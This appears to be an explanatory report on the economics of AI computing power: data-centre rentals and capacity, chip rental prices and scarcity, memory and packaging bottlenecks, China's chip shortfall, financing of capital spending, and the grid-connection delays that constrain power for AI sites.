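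A data centre can change users quickly without changing owners. xAI trained its Grok models at Colossus 1, but since May 2026 Anthropic has rented the whole site, which holds about 280,000 H100e, along with part of Colossus 2. The deal added capacity equal to almost a quarter of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025. The price is $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can leave on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's stock-market filing, quoted by Willison (2026). The companies have since enlarged the deal. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers the full capacity, which it expects to do in December 2026.

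Google probably owns more AI chips than any other company, but it has also agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs, or about 280,000 H100e, from SpaceX starting in October 2026. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX had 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026, of which around 1.1 million were available to SpaceXAI. Google's rental and the larger Anthropic deal reduce what SpaceXAI can use, while new chips at Colossus 2 increase it.

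### The world total

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025, but probably only 12 to 16 million were in operation. The sales estimates rely mainly on revenue, which a company such as Nvidia records when it delivers the chips. Delivery is often to a manufacturer that still has to build them into servers, which then need a finished building and electricity. CoreWeave, a cloud company, said in May 2025 that installation took it about three months, and by the end of the year it had cut this to weeks. Faults can add more time, as in early 2025, when overheating racks delayed many GB200 installations for months.

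Chip sales are growing so fast that even a short installation delay greatly reduces the total in use. If every chip takes one quarter to install, the chips running at the end of 2025 are those sold by the end of September, which Epoch AI estimates at 16 million H100e. If installation takes two quarters, the total falls to 12 million.

The medians for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the higher operating total and 51% of the lower one. Epoch AI judges that the five probably had less than half. The rest served smaller developers, companies running freely downloadable models, and systems that recommend posts and advertisements, generate images or control robots. The five developers' computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's stock tripled, so their share rose.

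The peak computing power of the world's stock of AI chips grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. At that pace, cumulative sales would reach roughly 50 million H100e by the end of 2026. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page. Those chips equal 2 million H100e, more than OpenAI's fleet nine months earlier.

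### The largest sites

Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centres with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts. The five largest account for 28% of that power. These are the estimates for late November 2026:

| Site | Owner | Main users | IT power (megawatts) | H100e | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
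| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

New Carlisle ranks second by electrical power but third by computing power, because its Trainium2 chips do less arithmetic per watt than the Nvidia chips at Abilene. Colossus 2 has 85% as much computing power as OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025.

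The Colossus 2 figure is a recent revision. On November 6, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put the site at 946 megawatts, behind New Carlisle. An earlier estimate of its computing power was 1.1 million H100e. The new power figure is 1.32 times the old one, which is within Epoch AI's usual margin of error, a factor of 1.4. The order of the top two sites is therefore less certain than it appears in the table.

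Several sites will be much larger if construction goes to plan. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. In the same year, New Carlisle should reach 1,925 megawatts, OpenAI's Stargate site in New Mexico 1,750 and Meta's Hyperion 1,632. Colossus 2 should be complete in 2027, at 1,531 megawatts.

### Forecasts for 2026 against results

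Such schedules have tended to slip by months. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) forecast that five sites would pass 1 gigawatt of facility power during 2026. The last column below shows each site's current IT power multiplied by Epoch AI's standard peak PUEs, 1.2 and 1.4.

| Site | Forecast month for 1 gigawatt | Facility power in late November 2026 (gigawatts) |
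|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January | 1.2–1.5 |
| Colossus 2 | February | 1.5–1.7 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March (borderline) | 0.8–0.9 |
| Prometheus | May | 0.8–0.9 |
| Stargate Abilene | July | 1.0–1.2 |

New Carlisle and Colossus 2 have clearly passed one gigawatt, but both did so later than forecast. New Carlisle had 470,000 H100e in February and 690,000 in late March, and only the March figure implies more than a gigawatt. Colossus 2 had 560,000 H100e in early April, which needs at most about two-thirds of a gigawatt. Abilene is at or slightly above one gigawatt, some months after its forecast date. Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta remain below one gigawatt even at the higher PUE.

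Prometheus also fell short of a more recent forecast. In mid-2026 Epoch AI expected it to have a million H100e by October, but the latest estimate of 770,000 is barely above the 760,000 recorded in May. Either construction slowed or Epoch AI had overestimated how much was already there.

Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to be the most powerful AI data centre of 2026, with 1.4 million H100e, and it now leads with slightly more. Fairwater Wisconsin's first phase was due in March and was running by mid-April, but the site's expected completion has moved from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028. In this small sample, the late sites were a few months to more than half a year behind schedule. Such delays matter when computing power doubles in well under a year, but they have not stopped the growth.

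### Why the growth rates differ

| What is growing | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| World stock of AI computing power | 2025 | about 3× |
| World stock of AI computing power | Year to mid-2026 | 2.6× |
| Computing power sold each quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5× |
| Computing power of the largest site | Since August 2024 | 3.3× |
| IT power of the leading site | September 2024 to November 2026 | about 2.6× |
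| OpenAI's computing power | 2025 | 4.5× |
| OpenAI's spending on computing power | Recent trend | 3× |
| Anthropic's spending on computing power | Recent trend | 4× |

According to Epoch AI, sales of new computing power grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and have since grown 2.5-fold a year. After such a surge, the total stock of computing power grows faster than sales for a while. If the world started with 1 million chips and added 3 million in the first year, 7.5 million in the second and 18.75 million in the third, annual additions would grow 2.5-fold each year, while the stock would grow 4-fold, then 2.9-fold, then 2.6-fold. The fall in the stock's growth from 3-fold to 2.6-fold is therefore to be expected if sales grow steadily. Epoch AI sees some signs that sales growth is slowing further, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a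 pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months, faster than the world's total, because companies are putting more chips in one place. The largest site's electrical power has grown more slowly. Colossus 1 became the largest site in September 2024 with 100,000 H100s, which needed about 145 megawatts at 1,453 watts each. Colossus 2 has 8.6 times as much electrical power and almost 15 times as much computing power, because its chips do more arithmetic per watt.

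OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power can grow faster than the world total because their share of it is rising, which cannot continue indefinitely. Anthropic's spending is growing faster than OpenAI's, from a lower base. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025.

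Spending doesn't reliably indicate capacity when prices change. In 2025 newer chips made each H100e cheaper, and OpenAI's computing power grew faster than its computing bill. In 2026 some buyers are paying far more. Google's deal with SpaceX costs $920 million a month, or about $4.50 per H100e-hour, compared with prices of $1.30 to $1.60 in August 2025. Anthropic told investors that it used $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term commitments in the third quarter, about half its total computing bill. According to the filing, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), such capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts. A fourfold rise in Anthropic's spending may therefore buy much less than four times the capacity.

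Some analysts cited by Epoch AI expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each at the end of 2026. If the chips OpenAI adds are about as efficient as the GB200, it would have between 5.5 and 6.7 million H100e. Anthropic would probably have fewer for the same power because of its Trainium2 chips.

### What Anthropic's computing power does

Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing, filed in October 2026, gives an unusually detailed view of how a frontier developer divides its computing bill. Tom's Hardware worked out the split from the accounts:

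| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All computing and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (52%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |

Anthropic's spending on research and internal use grew almost fivefold, while the cost of serving customers grew 2.3-fold, even though revenue grew 14-fold. Cheaper inference partly explains why the cost of serving customers grew so much less than revenue. But Anthropic also says that customers wanted more computing power than it had, and that it runs all its work on a single shared pool of chips. It could have moved more chips from research to customers and evidently chose not to, so the shortage in that half-year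 seems to have affected customers more than research. OpenAI divided its computing power about equally between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

Even the $5.93 billion is a poor guide to the size of one training run, because it includes inference for Anthropic's own staff, experiments, and models that Anthropic never released. If final training runs took between 10% and 23% of it, the range that Denain and Wu found at three other developers, they would have cost $0.6 billion to $1.4 billion. That is 7% to 15% of the whole bill, and the company would have divided it among all the models it released in those six months.

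The size of a training cluster is only an upper limit on the number of chips used in a training run. Meta had a cluster of 100,000 H100s, but the largest run it disclosed in 2025 used 32,000. That run was for Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta never released.

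## Is computing power scarce, and can chip makers and investors supply more?

The most direct sign of scarcity is the hourly price of renting a chip. Rents normally fall as a chip ages, because newer chips do more work per dollar, but in 2026 rents rose for both old and new chips. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, most of the industry had expected H100 and H200 rents to fall once Blackwell chips became common.

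| Chip | Type of price | Earlier price per GPU-hour | Later price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | One-year contract | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) |
| H100 | Market rate, Silicon Data | Just under $2 (January 2026) | Nearly $3 (August) |
| H100 | Nebius's on-demand rate | $3.85 (September) | $4.50 (October) |
| B200 | Market rate, Silicon Data | Just under $5 (January) | $5.50–5.80 (August) |
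| B200 | Spot market, Ornn | $2.31 (early March) | $4.95 (six weeks later) |
| B200 | Nebius's on-demand rate | $7.15 (September) | $8.50 (October) |

The contract prices are from SemiAnalysis, as noted by 2ooks (2026). The Silicon Data figures are from a Russian news report, *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), and the Ornn figures are from Tunguz's *GPU Spot Prices Surge 114% in Six Weeks* (2026). The new rates for Nebius, a cloud company, are from Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

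The sources disagree about how high prices are. Silicon Data put the B200 at just under $5 in January, but Ornn put it at less than half that in March. In mid-October an index of actual H100 deals was $2.74, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Comparing a transaction price from the winter with an advertised price from the autumn would therefore exaggerate the increase.

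But every price series rose. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, using Ornn's data, found in October that rents had risen since January by 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100 (Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*). EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200's implied rental price at $9.52 in late November. The H100's rise is smaller but better evidence of scarcity, because more expensive memory raises the cost of making a new chip but doesn't affect the sunk cost of an H100 bought in 2023.

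Buyers also had to wait. SemiAnalysis found in the spring that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. In June the head of Baseten, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, said its suppliers wanted about 94% more to renew B200 contracts. An order of 1,000 GPUs took 12 to 15 months to arrive, according to Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA B200 Lease Rates Set to Double* (2026).

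For subscribers, the shortage meant rationing. Scientific American reported that in late March heavy users of Claude were reaching their five-hour usage limits within 20 minutes. Anthropic made allowances run down faster at peak hours and stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began to close Sora, its video generator, as use of its coding assistant surged. But usage limits are weaker evidence of a shortage than rents are. A subscriber who uses ten times as much costs roughly ten times as much to serve, so a company that charges a flat fee has a reason to set limits even when it has spare chips.

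Anthropic says in its prospectus that it is "compute-constrained", which is consistent with the accounts that Tom's Hardware analysed. Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it can't add much when demand jumps. Its revenue per dollar of computing rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. More efficient models probably explain part of that increase, but customers competing for a nearly fixed supply would also push the figure up.

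### Demand for tokens against capacity

In May 2026 Epoch AI compared the number of tokens the world's chips could produce with the number people seemed to want. To estimate supply, it counted the 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, which made up about 40% of the world's peak computing power. It assumed that they all ran Kimi K2.6 and gave each user at least 35 tokens a second. After correcting for measured performance, it estimated that these chips could produce 20 billion output tokens a second for short requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million a second for requests of 128,000.

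According to Epoch AI, peak computing power was growing 3.4-fold a year and memory bandwidth 4.1-fold. Inference needs both, so Epoch AI projected that total capacity would grow at the slower rate in the long run, about 3.4-fold a year.

Demand is harder to measure. Google was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, counting input as well as output. Exponential View, a research newsletter, put the total for all providers at around 5 billion. Both figures had been growing about tenfold a year. Epoch AI also estimated demand from software engineers, the heaviest users. Meta's staff each used about a million output tokens a day, and some Apple engineers had a daily allowance of $300, which would buy 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI every day. If that share of all engineers used AI daily,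 they would need about 200 million output tokens a second at Meta's rate, or 4 billion if each used the full Apple allowance.

At these growth rates, demand gains on capacity by a factor of 2.9 each year. From the levels above, it would overtake capacity after the following times:

| Length of request (tokens) | Capacity (output tokens per second) | If demand starts at 4 billion | If demand starts at 200 million |
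|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 1.5 years | 4.3 years |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 5 months | 3.2 years |
| 128,000 | 500 million | Already short | 10 months |

The answers range from "already" to more than four years, so the comparison can't show when a shortage would begin, but it does suggest that computing power for long agentic tasks would run short first. The supply estimate leaves out the other 60% of the world's computing power, which makes it too low, but it also assumes that developers use none of the Blackwell chips for research, which makes it too high.

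A more basic problem is that the tenfold growth rate is a poor measure of demand for large models, which is where the shortage is supposed to be. Google's and Exponential View's figures count the tokens providers processed, and chip capacity limits that number. If the count grew tenfold while capacity for a fixed model grew 3.4-fold, providers must have used spare capacity, run their chips more efficiently or moved customers to smaller models. Epoch AI acknowledges that smaller and more efficient models may have made the growth possible.

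Efficiency is also the main reason to doubt that such a gap will last. According to Epoch AI, the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Even a 9-fold fall would roughly offset a tenfold rise in demand for work of today's quality. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5. The choice of model matters just as much. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using frontier models, or billions using efficient open ones.

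However, cheaper tokens attract new uses, and rents rose in 2026 even though efficiency was improving quickly. Efficiency has so far not balanced supply and demand at the old prices, but higher prices can always balance them by driving out the uses that people value least. Epoch AI expects everyday users to move to small models while people doing coding and other lucrative work keep using large ones. SemiAnalysis argues that AI tools return five to ten times their cost. If so, prices could rise much further before many customers cut back.

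### Wafers, packaging and memory

Whether high prices lead to more chips depends on the supply of packaging, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced silicon wafers, which fabs cut into pieces called dies. TSMC's packaging process, CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"), places the dies and memory on a base with very fine wiring.

Epoch AI estimated that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its most advanced wafers. It concludes that packaging and memory were the main bottlenecks that year. The shares alone don't quite prove this, because hardly anything except AI chips needs CoWoS or HBM, so AI companies would use most of both even in a glut. But the shares do show that AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding phone makers, while there are few other users of packaging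 or HBM to outbid.

TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced wafers. A new cutting-edge fab takes four to five years to build, and TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026. In the meantime, AI companies can take a larger share of the existing supply of 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers a year, but three doublings of a 12% share would take nearly every advanced wafer in the world.

**Packaging.** TSMC has expanded packaging much faster. Its CoWoS capacity rose from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Even so, Parekh, in *AI*, called packaging the new bottleneck in August 2026, and I-Connect007's *Too Important to Ignore* says it could remain one through 2028. One reason is that packages are growing, so fewer fit on each wafer. Nvidia's Rubin chip joins two large processor dies to eight stacks of memory,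 each 12 dies high, and TSMC plans packages more than twice the size of this year's by 2028. CoPoS, a newer method that needs less silicon in the base, should reach pilot production in 2026 and mass production around 2029.

**Memory.** SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The evidence of shortage is strongest for memory because it shows up in prices. HBM rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips to 63% in the two years to spring 2026. Ordinary server memory is scarce too. Akash Network, a marketplace for computing power, cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that contract prices would rise 13% to 18% in the third quarter and keep rising through the second half of 2027. It also cites Morgan Stanley's estimate that a rack of Rubin chips costs about $7.8 million, nearly twice the cost of a GB300 rack, with a large increase in the cost of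 memory. Lennart Heim told Scientific American that manufacturers want to make more memory but lack clean-room space, the dust-free factory floor that chipmaking requires. If TrendForce is right, new factories won't end the shortage before 2028.

Despite this, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Better designs account for much of this growth. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, only 31% more than the 4.5 million it sold in 2025, but each will do far more arithmetic on average. Google's chips have increased in both number and average computing power. Broadcom shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while their total computing power doubled, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Chip makers can clearly supply more computing power, but rents have risen because buyers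 wanted even more than they supplied.

### China has the electricity but not the chips

China has cheap power and builds data centres quickly, but it cannot freely buy or make advanced chips. It has about 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity of all kinds in operation and another 50 under construction or announced, while the United States has 56 in operation, according to Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026), a Hungarian report that draws on the Financial Times. In Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, electricity costs 0.358 yuan per kilowatt-hour, less than half the price in Beijing. New data centres typically take 12 to 18 months to build in China and 18 to 24 in the United States.

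Huawei's campus at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, shows how little computing power this can yield. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated its capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI again started from satellite images of the cooling equipment, and inferred the mix of chips from Huawei's sales. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* puts the number of chips at about 113,000, nearly all of them Huawei's Ascend 910C. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100e, or 476 H100e per megawatt, about 40% of the figure for Colossus 2.

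On the newer estimate for Colossus 2, Horinger's computing power falls to about 5.5% of Colossus 2's. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a larger Chinese campus with 123,000 H100e, or roughly 8% of Colossus 2. Either comparison leads to much the same conclusion.

Horinger's buildings also have spare capacity. Four of them could support 286 megawatts, but Epoch AI expects only 216 to be in use when all four are running, because about 24% of the area's racks reportedly stand empty. The racks could just as easily be empty for lack of tenants as for lack of chips. Huawei's production figures are stronger evidence of a chip shortage. Epoch AI expects the company to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, which together will have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's output, and identifies HBM as the binding constraint. Export controls keep most foreign HBM out of China, and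 Chinese manufacturers have only begun to make their own. Huawei has responded by fitting half of this year's chips with slower memory and designing them for prefill, the stage of inference that depends less on memory speed.

Epoch AI projects that Huawei's main constraint will shift from the supply of usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the weaker performance of each chip. Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM would fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM as China could make in 2028, its output would reach only 11% of Nvidia's.

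Money may explain part of the gap. Goldman Sachs expected the largest Chinese companies to invest about $102 billion in 2026, against $764 billion for the largest American ones, according to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026). But low spending is partly a result of the shortage, because so few good chips are for sale. Cheap electricity and quick construction evidently cannot make up for a lack of chips.

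### Who pays

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, pay for most of the build-out. Their capital expenditure was $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 118% from a year earlier, according to Understanding AI (2026). In the first nine months of 2026 it equalled 2.3% of American GDP, compared with 1.33% in 2025. Some of the money is spent abroad or on things other than AI equipment, so this share indicates the scale of the spending, not AI's exact weight in the economy. The consensus estimate of capital expenditure for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, The Next Web (2026) reported, and analysts expect well over $1 trillion in 2027.

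Until recently these companies could pay for all their capex out of operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests. From 2023 to early 2026 their capex grew about 70% a year and their operating cash flow 23%. Epoch AI extended both trends and projected that capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. It did so slightly earlier, in the second quarter, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). By autumn, capex exceeded operating cash flow at all five companies except Microsoft. On Epoch AI's trends, Google and Meta would not have reached that point until 2027.

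All five companies remain profitable even when they spend more cash than they take in, because accountants spread the cost of a chip over its useful life. But they now need outside capital. Alphabet, Google's parent, raised $85 billion by selling shares, as The Decoder reported, and Amazon sold bonds. If capital spending and cash flow start out equal and keep growing at 70% and 23% a year, outside investors will have to fund 28% of the spending after one year and 48% after two.

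### How Anthropic borrowed $50 billion

Frontier developers have much less cash than the companies they rent from. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion programme of data centres and chips, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt financing for the programme.

About $34.5 billion of it pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. A company created for this deal borrows the money from investment funds and banks, buys the systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The rent repays the lenders, who can claim the systems if Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, guarantees $30 billion of the debt up to a limit, so it would cover most of the loss if the rent and the resale value of the systems fell short. The largest guaranteed portion pays 5.75%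 interest. The remaining $4.5 billion has no guarantee, ranks behind the rest for repayment and pays 8.5%.

A similar arrangement raised $15.2 billion for five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of IT power. Lenders pay for construction. Fluidstack rents the finished buildings and supplies the capacity to Anthropic. Google covers part of the losses if Fluidstack fails to pay.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing. The $4.5 billion lent without a guarantee supports this view, because it shows that some investors will take on Anthropic's credit risk directly at an acceptable price. But that is only 13% of the TPU loan, and for the rest, lenders relied on the backing of suppliers that profit when Anthropic buys more. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 gigawatts this way by 2028. At the first deal's cost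 per gigawatt, that could mean nearly $700 billion of debt. Guarantees on that scale would be riskier than a single one for $30 billion, especially since a slump in AI would bring claims on many of them at once.

### Can the spending continue?

The optimistic case rests on revenue. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Exponential View estimates that industry-wide AI revenue reached an annual rate of $345 billion in October, 4.2 times the level a year earlier. As recently as April 2026, Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* cited a calculation that the industry needed $600 billion a year to justify its infrastructure and was earning $50–100 billion. The same article warned that falling inference costs might strand older chips. Chip rents have since risen, which suggests otherwise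 and makes older chips better security for a loan.

Anthropic's position has improved in the same way. Tom's Hardware calculated that Anthropic's five largest computing deals would cost $103 billion a year once suppliers delivered everything, more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue. By October, its annualized revenue was $81 billion. Exponential View argues that revenue growth of about 2% a month through 2030 would cover Anthropic's costs.

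There are still signs of strain. OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion in its latest funding round but raised $11 billion. Among 85,000 businesses that use the payments company Ramp, the share paying for Anthropic's services has barely grown since July, though existing customers are spending much more. Shares in debt-heavy data centre operators fell sharply in October. Ruppel (2026), in *Digital Power Digest*, estimates that the large cloud companies have $3 trillion of AI commitments off their balance sheets, and describes Nvidia's efforts to help arrange backing for up to $500 billion of investment. If suppliers, customers and lenders all depend on the same forecast of AI revenue, a shortfall would hurt them all at once.

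These arguments mostly concern the next year or two, and the evidence suggests that spending will continue over that period. Over a longer period, the size of the economy matters more than investors' mood. If the five companies' capital spending kept growing 70% a year while American GDP grew 5% a year in money terms, that spending would rise from 2.3% of GDP in 2026 to about 10% in 2029. Epoch AI notes that faster growth in chip production would require dramatic economic changes. Large productivity gains from AI might bring about such changes, but without them spending growth has to slow within a few years.

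Computing power would keep growing at that point. Chip sales measured in computing power have grown 2.5-fold a year while capital spending grew 1.7-fold, which suggests that each dollar bought roughly 1.5 times as much computing power as the year before. If spending stayed flat and that improvement continued, sales of new computing power would still grow about 50% a year. Expensive memory could make that rate hard to sustain.

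## How does an AI data centre get its electricity, and can power stop the build-out?

A data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment uses about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces. Most data centres buy their electricity from the grid. Utilities (electricity companies) and regional grid operators run this network of power plants, high-voltage transmission lines and local wires. Developers can order chips a year ahead, but a new grid connection often takes much longer, so some have started to generate their own power.

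### From an empty site to a live connection

*Speed to Power*, a presentation for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Kahrl and Frick, 2026), divides the process of connecting to the grid into six steps: inquiry, request, studies, agreement, construction and service. The developer asks the utility whether a site has spare capacity and then files a formal request. At some point it must show that it controls the land and put down a deposit. Engineers add the new customer to a computer model of the grid and simulate the hours of highest demand. If a line or transformer would overload, the utility estimates the cost of an upgrade and the developer decides whether to continue. Once the developer and the utility sign an agreement, work can start on the upgrades and on a substation at the site, where transformers lower the transmission voltage to a level the buildings can use.

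Several of these steps now take longer than building the data centre. The largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI. The International Energy Agency (IEA, 2026) reports longer waits for transformers, gas turbines and grid connections, and in 2025 it reported a similar range for new transmission lines.

| What the developer waits for | Wait |
|---|---|
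| Construction of the largest AI data centres | Under 2 years |
| Transformers | 2–3 years |
| New transmission lines in advanced economies | 4–8 years |
| Gas turbines | About 5 years |
| Grid connection, in many jurisdictions | Up to 5–10 years |

*A Framework for Streamlining Large Load Interconnection* (Powell, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites a developer who a few years ago could get electricity within a year almost anywhere in the United States. Upgrades and connection may now take five to seven years or more. The American power industry had little need to build between 2000 and 2023, because demand barely grew and utilities still had spare capacity from earlier decades (Fortune, 2026).

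The queue itself causes part of the delay. If one project drops out, the upgrades it would have paid for disappear from the model, and engineers may have to redo the studies of the projects behind it. Power plants wait in a separate but similar queue. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) reports that developers withdrew 72% of the power plant requests they had made since 2000, and that the median wait for a connection rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. This second queue also affects data centres, because they need new power plants as well as wires.

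Data centre developers lengthen their own queue by applying in several places at once. This makes sense for each developer because a single application might get stuck and a data centre can serve customers from almost anywhere. Some analysts cited by Powell and colleagues think only one request in ten will lead to a data centre. In Texas, which has never used more than about 86 gigawatts at once, requests from large customers rose from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to more than 230 in January 2026. Data centres accounted for around three-quarters of the 2024 total.

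The waits in the table are therefore a poor guide to how long the best-placed projects take. A developer that applies in ten places can build where it gets an answer first, and it can open a campus in stages as power arrives. This is probably how some sites open within two years even though a connection can take five.

### A month's delay can cost more than a year's electricity

Developers work hard to avoid the queue because one gigawatt of IT power is so expensive. It takes $26 billion of computing equipment and $12 billion of construction. Epoch AI converts these sums into yearly costs by multiplying each by a capital recovery factor, which spreads the purchase over the life of the asset and adds the return that investors require. The factor is 0.24 for servers and networks and 0.13 for buildings, which last longer.

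For electricity, Epoch AI assumes that the equipment draws 71% of its capacity on average, that the PUE is 1.14 and that a kilowatt-hour costs 8.34 cents. The price is an average of industrial rates in 2024, weighted towards the states with the most data centre projects. The yearly consumption is

1 gigawatt × 8,760 hours × 0.71 × 1.14 ≈ 7,090 gigawatt-hours,

which costs about $0.59 billion.

| One gigawatt of IT power | Purchase price | Cost per year | Cost per year with electricity at double the price |
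|---|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | $26 billion | $6.24 billion | $6.24 billion |
| Construction | $12 billion | $1.56 billion | $1.56 billion |
| Electricity | – | $0.59 billion | $1.18 billion |
| Total | $38 billion | $8.39 billion | $8.98 billion |

Doubling the price of electricity adds 7% to the total. The table leaves out maintenance, staff and taxes, but Epoch AI's fuller model gives a similar total, $8.5 billion. The yearly cost depends far more on how long the servers last than on the price of power. It is about $13 billion if they last three years and $7 billion if they last seven. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* also treats the cost of electricity as negligible compared with hardware and construction.

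A gigawatt of GB200s provides about 1.2 million H100e, so the electricity costs less than 6 cents per H100e-hour. Google is paying SpaceX about $4.50 per H100e-hour, so electricity would be a minor expense even at five times the normal price.

Delay is much more expensive. The equipment and buildings in the table cost $7.8 billion a year, or $650 million a month, whether or not they run. If they sit finished but without power for a month, the owner loses more than the site's electricity bill for a year. To avoid a year's delay, the owner could pay triple the normal price of electricity for six years and still save money. A careful developer would not buy the chips until it was sure of the power, but a year's delay would then lose it a year of revenue instead.

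A dedicated power plant is affordable relative to the cost of an AI data centre. The IEA puts the capital cost of a cutting-edge AI data centre at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, five to ten times that of a nuclear plant. A developer that paid nuclear prices for its own generation would add 10–20% to the cost of the project.

### Agreements to use less at peak hours

The cheapest way to shorten the wait is to promise the grid operator that the data centre will cut its demand when the grid is at capacity. Grids have enough lines and power plants for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so much of that equipment is idle the rest of the time. According to Works in Progress, 42% of the capacity in ERCOT, the grid that covers most of Texas, went unused for half of 2024.

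Ostrovsky cites an estimate that American grids could serve another 76 gigawatts if data centres cut their annual energy use by 0.25% by partly shutting down at peak times. For one site, that equals 22 hours of full shutdown a year, or 44 hours at half power. At the yearly cost of $8.5 billion per gigawatt, the idle time would cost about $21 million per gigawatt a year, about as much as one day of delay.

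Kahrl and Frick describe several versions of this bargain. The Southwest Power Pool, in the central United States, offers a temporary one. The customer cuts its demand when the operator tells it to until the upgrades are ready, and then becomes an ordinary customer. Other versions are permanent, with limits agreed in advance or set by the operator as conditions change. PJM, the largest American grid operator, covers a territory that stretches from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina. In December 2025 the federal energy regulator, FERC, ordered PJM to develop interruptible services for data centres that share a site with a power plant.

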